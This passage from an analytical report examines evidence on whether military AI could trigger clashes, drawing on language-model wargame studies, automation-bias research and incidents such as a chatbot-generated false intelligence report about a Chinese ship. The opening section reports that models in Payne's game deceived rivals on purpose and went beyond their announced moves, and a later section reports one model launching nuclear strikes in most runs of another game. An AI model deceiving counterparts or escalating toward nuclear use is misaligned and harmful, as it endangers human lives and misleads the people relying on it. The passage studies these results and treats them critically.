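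Payne argues that the models' written reasoning shows a kind of strategic psychology: they work out what a rival believes, deceive it on purpose and assess their own weaknesses. Claude, for example, usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further in most of its higher-level moves. Payne also suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that pressure can overcome this reluctance. GPT-5.2's record fits this idea, though he cannot prove that training is the cause. He also suspects that models may lack the fear that has helped to keep human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. This is more speculative, since this game also had no human players for comparison.

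The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A concession therefore lost territory and gained nothing, which makes it much less surprising that no model made one.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that escalation can depend heavily on how a game is set up. They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let each side set its own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of the game, whereas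 Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and let players make free-form moves instead of choosing from Payne's menu.

Even if they are right about objectives, this is only partly reassuring, because a staff officer who asks a model for advice will nearly always give it an objective. Their third version is therefore the closest to how a military would use a model.

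Users can also make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change they tried. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. This is good evidence that the early results did not reflect a fixed property of language models. But the study did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and a different one-sentence instruction could probably make a model more aggressive.

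The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project by CSIS and the company Scale AI. They gave eight US and Chinese models 151 short scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

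Payne's 95% and this 2% are closer than they look, because one is a share of games and the other a share of answers. An average game in his tournament had about 16 turns and two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one nuclear strike) = 1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

Counting therefore explains part of the gap, and the rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest.

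GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). That study used a deliberately amoral board game in which the enemy could not retaliate and the instructions never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, even when it was winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. A model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, let alone in a real crisis.

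Models also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Inconsistency could be worse in a military adviser than a steady bias, since a commander can learn to discount advice that is always hawkish. However, the benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with each other just as often.

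### Officials, cadets and the public

Experiments with people have mostly tested narrower questions. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) placed national security professionals in crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. Real governments would surely be less uniform, but the difference makes sense because shooting down a drone kills no crew.

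This restraint would make clashes less severe but not necessarily rarer, since Lin-Greenberg also expects drones to make leaders more willing to use force. His wargames tested how people respond to attacks on remotely piloted aircraft. An autonomous drone killing a foreign sailor is a very different case, and the wargames give no reason to expect the same restraint there.

RAND's wargame came closer to that case. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during play. Deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, but according to RAND's findings, as DefenceTalk reproduced them, people and machines now have to interpret each other as well. The game supports the argument that speed is dangerous only as an illustration, because its players used imagined weapons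 under rules that RAND had written. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios.

CSIS used a stricter method in early 2023, when it ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial. Players faced a rival whose AI capability was uncertain. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This is mild evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI is enough to make leaders reckless. It provides little evidence about what happens when the AI gives those leaders a false report.

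That depends partly on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, the riskiest period may be soon after a new system arrives, when its users have had brief training and a few good experiences with it.

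Soldiers may do better than the public, though. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant identified an aircraft, received advice and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training is a plausible reason, but the study cannot prove it, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. They were also completing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from those of a watch officer facing an unidentified aircraft approaching at night.

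Kahn and colleagues add that people can trust machines too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better military AI will make fewer errors, but people may therefore be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

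### From simulated leaders to real analysts

The biggest difference between the language model experiments and a real crisis is the AI's job. In the games by Rivera's team and by Payne, the models in effect acted as heads of state, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Militaries use AI mainly as an analyst. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

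An AI that analyzes intelligence can cause a clash without recommending one, for example by leaving out of a summary the only report that the other side had announced its missile test a week earlier. A model that scores perfectly on every test of restraint could still make this mistake. Given how militaries use AI today, a model's accuracy probably matters more than how hawkish it is.

Games also push their players to act. League and Dawson list this among the known faults of wargames, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues did not let models ask for more information. A real leader can wait, telephone the other capital or order another satellite pass, so the games probably overstate escalation. The surveys of automation bias may understate that bias, since their participants were not exhausted or frightened and had no superior demanding an answer.

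A more useful experiment would put experienced officers under time pressure, give them a real AI system's briefing with an error planted in it, and have a human team play the other side. The most important result, which none of these studies measured, would be how often the officers opened fire because of the error.

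## What recent wars and near misses show

The closest known case to an AI-triggered clash was in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, relying on AI, had wrongly reported that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. CNN broke the story that September (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

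### The Chinese ship

According to CNN reporting described in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

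The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers would probably have been wary of a page of chatbot output, but the intelligence report looked like any other. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft had taken off and armed boarding teams had got ready before officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

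CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Retellings disagree about who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, while Schuler and The Maritime Executive credit officials who reviewed the analyst's work.

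No official account appears to have followed. Days after the story broke, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter cites press reports, so it does not independently confirm what happened.

One of CNN's sources probably overstated the danger in saying that the episode "almost started a war". Boarding a cargo ship would not have been an interstate clash as defined here, which requires force between two militaries. It would have become one only if a Chinese warship had intervened or Beijing had retaliated later. China has sent naval escorts to nearby waters since 2008, so neither was impossible.

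But China has put up with similar treatment before. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China protested furiously, but neither side fired. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. TRT World attributes the bombing to flawed intelligence. It did not lead to fighting either. China's navy is far stronger now, and its leaders might be less patient, but most boardings of this kind would probably end in a diplomatic crisis rather than a military clash.

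These cases also show that analysts can make the same mistake without AI, but in 2026 it took little work. One person with a chatbot could produce a finished report on a nuclear shipment, apparently without a second analyst having to agree. The chatbot did not recommend force, so neither tests of restraint nor the rules on nuclear launches and autonomous weapons would have caught the problem.

Officials caught the error, which is somewhat reassuring, but they caught it very late. They had time to check because a cargo ship is slow. They might not have had time if the analyst had misidentified an approaching aircraft.

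### How well people check the machine

The selection of targets in Gaza and Iran provides more evidence about human checking. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an internal check had found errors in about 10% of cases. They said some checks by personnel took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating notes that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output.

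If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since tired officers can ignore a rule that requires independent examination. The officers' testimony is detailed and quite credible, but outsiders have no records to check it against.

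In Iran, US forces used Maven, a Palantir product that included Claude, to find targets and help choose weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners usually draw up many of a war's first targets in advance, which leaves more time to check them than that pace suggests. The US military could have spared the 125 people needed to spend an hour checking each of 1,000 targets in a single eight-hour shift.

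A check before the strike on the school in Minab might have found that the building's target entry was out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, the United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

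There were other chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

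It is harder to say how much AI contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the Pentagon's internal review. The reviewers blamed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, though the headline mentions only AI. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published them by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

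Petraeus, a retired US general, may well be right that a person made the final decision, but a person who approves a target without looking at a recent photograph adds little protection. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could help with old data, but it would not have helped with the 2019 note unless Maven could also read the tool that held the note.

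Lavender and Minab are evidence about how carefully people check AI during a war, but much weaker evidence about whether AI starts wars. In peacetime, proposals to strike another state are rare and usually go to senior leaders, who can spend hours questioning them, so checking should be better than it was in Gaza or Iran. The incident with the Chinese ship falls between war and peacetime, because the United States was at peace with China but US forces in the region were at war and used to acting quickly.

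An older case illustrates what good checking requires. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

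The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and had only a few minutes to decide. They would have done better to trust the computer, so although Petrov was right to distrust his, telling officers to be more sceptical of AI would prevent some errors and cause others. Officers need a second, independent source of information and time to consult it.

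In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter jet over the Red Sea and fired at another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network through which the ship and aircraft shared data, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's systems tagged both jets as "unknown", and observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew wrongly assumed that the network and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft were working. A similar failure near a rival's aircraft in peacetime could start a clash even without AI. Software that gave an aircraft a definite label without showing that data was missing would make a clash more likely.

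### Whether drones make states hold back

Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crew. The best-known real example is from June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had also held back by not firing at a crewed US patrol plane nearby.

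This fits the wargames well, though Trump had other reasons to avoid a war, and the United States still carried out a cyberattack. The unarmed Global Hawk could fly a planned route by itself, but people on the ground had planned the mission and were supervising it. Iran's decision to shoot did not depend on any choice made by the drone's software.

Russia and NATO had a similar encounter in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland overnight. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied aiming at Polish targets. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that generally fly to coordinates entered before launch. The Gerberas could steer themselves but did not choose targets, so they had very little autonomy in the sense that matters here.

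Nine days later, three crewed Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them, but nobody fired. The incidents also differed in other ways, such as the number of aircraft and how far they flew into NATO territory. Still, it is hard to imagine Poland and the Netherlands shooting down four piloted Russian aircraft so readily, or Russia responding so calmly if they had. Having no crew aboard probably made both the shooting and the restraint afterwards more likely. This supports the earlier suspicion that drones may make clashes more common but less severe.

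The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a reason not to expect too much restraint. India attacked sites in Pakistan on May 7 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both countries used many drones over the next few days. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in one night, and India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harop attack drones. By May 10 the two sides were striking each other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

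Drones let each government attack without risking pilots, but the fighting still intensified, and drones may have contributed by giving both sides an easy way to continue. A Harop drone can home in on a radar by itself or let an operator choose a target through its camera. Neither government appears to have published how much it let the drones decide. The conflict started because of a massacre and a political decision to respond with aircraft and missiles, not because of drones.

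Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on June 1, 2025 risked a more dangerous kind of escalation. Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia, and launched them at aircraft that included nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them. Pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and Ukraine's security service said software could finish the mission if the signal failed.

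Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, much like those it was already carrying out, and did not use nuclear weapons. So a state can lose part of its nuclear force to drones without escalating sharply. The evidence is limited, though, because Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and an attack that seemed to threaten those could draw a very different response.

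Ukraine is also where armed forces have gone furthest in using AI in combat. Both sides use it to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). A Ukrainian official said in 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Some attack drones can lock onto a target and keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the radio link, but they are only semi-autonomous because a pilot chooses the target.

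Letting drones find their own targets has been harder. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Today's software is probably much better, but the developer's comment suggests that militaries have a practical reason, as well as a legal one, to keep people choosing targets for now.

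In every case where the facts are public, people chose the targets or planned the routes, so none of these incidents shows how states would respond if a machine itself decided to attack.

### What the record leaves out

No AI-triggered clash has been publicly confirmed so far, but this is only weak evidence that AI rarely triggers clashes. Suppose that 20 interstate clashes have occurred since militaries began to rely on AI. The chance that AI triggered none of them would be 82% if AI triggers 1% of clashes, and 36% if it triggers 5%. A record with no AI-triggered clashes would therefore favour the lower figure by only a little more than two to one, and the real record may include some that were never publicly confirmed.

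Militaries rarely publicise near misses. The public learned about the Chinese ship only months later, because four people talked to reporters. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and the senators asked investigators to look for other failures that the Pentagon had not disclosed. Successes are even harder to see. If software correctly identifies a suspicious boat as a fishing vessel and a captain holds fire, there is no incident to report. We therefore cannot tell from the known cases whether AI has caused more dangerous moments than it has prevented.

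The cause of an incident can be hard to establish even between allies. After a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet while most observers suspected a Patriot missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. The cause could therefore have been a pilot or a highly automated air defence system. Rivals who had just fired on each other would have much less reason to share their data.

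The largest gap in the evidence concerns speed. No two armed forces that both rely heavily on autonomous weapons are known to have fought each other. Ukraine and Russia come closest, but their operators still choose most targets, and their war began with a decision by Russia's leaders. The flash war hypothesis is therefore untested, and the absence of such a war so far is not evidence against it.
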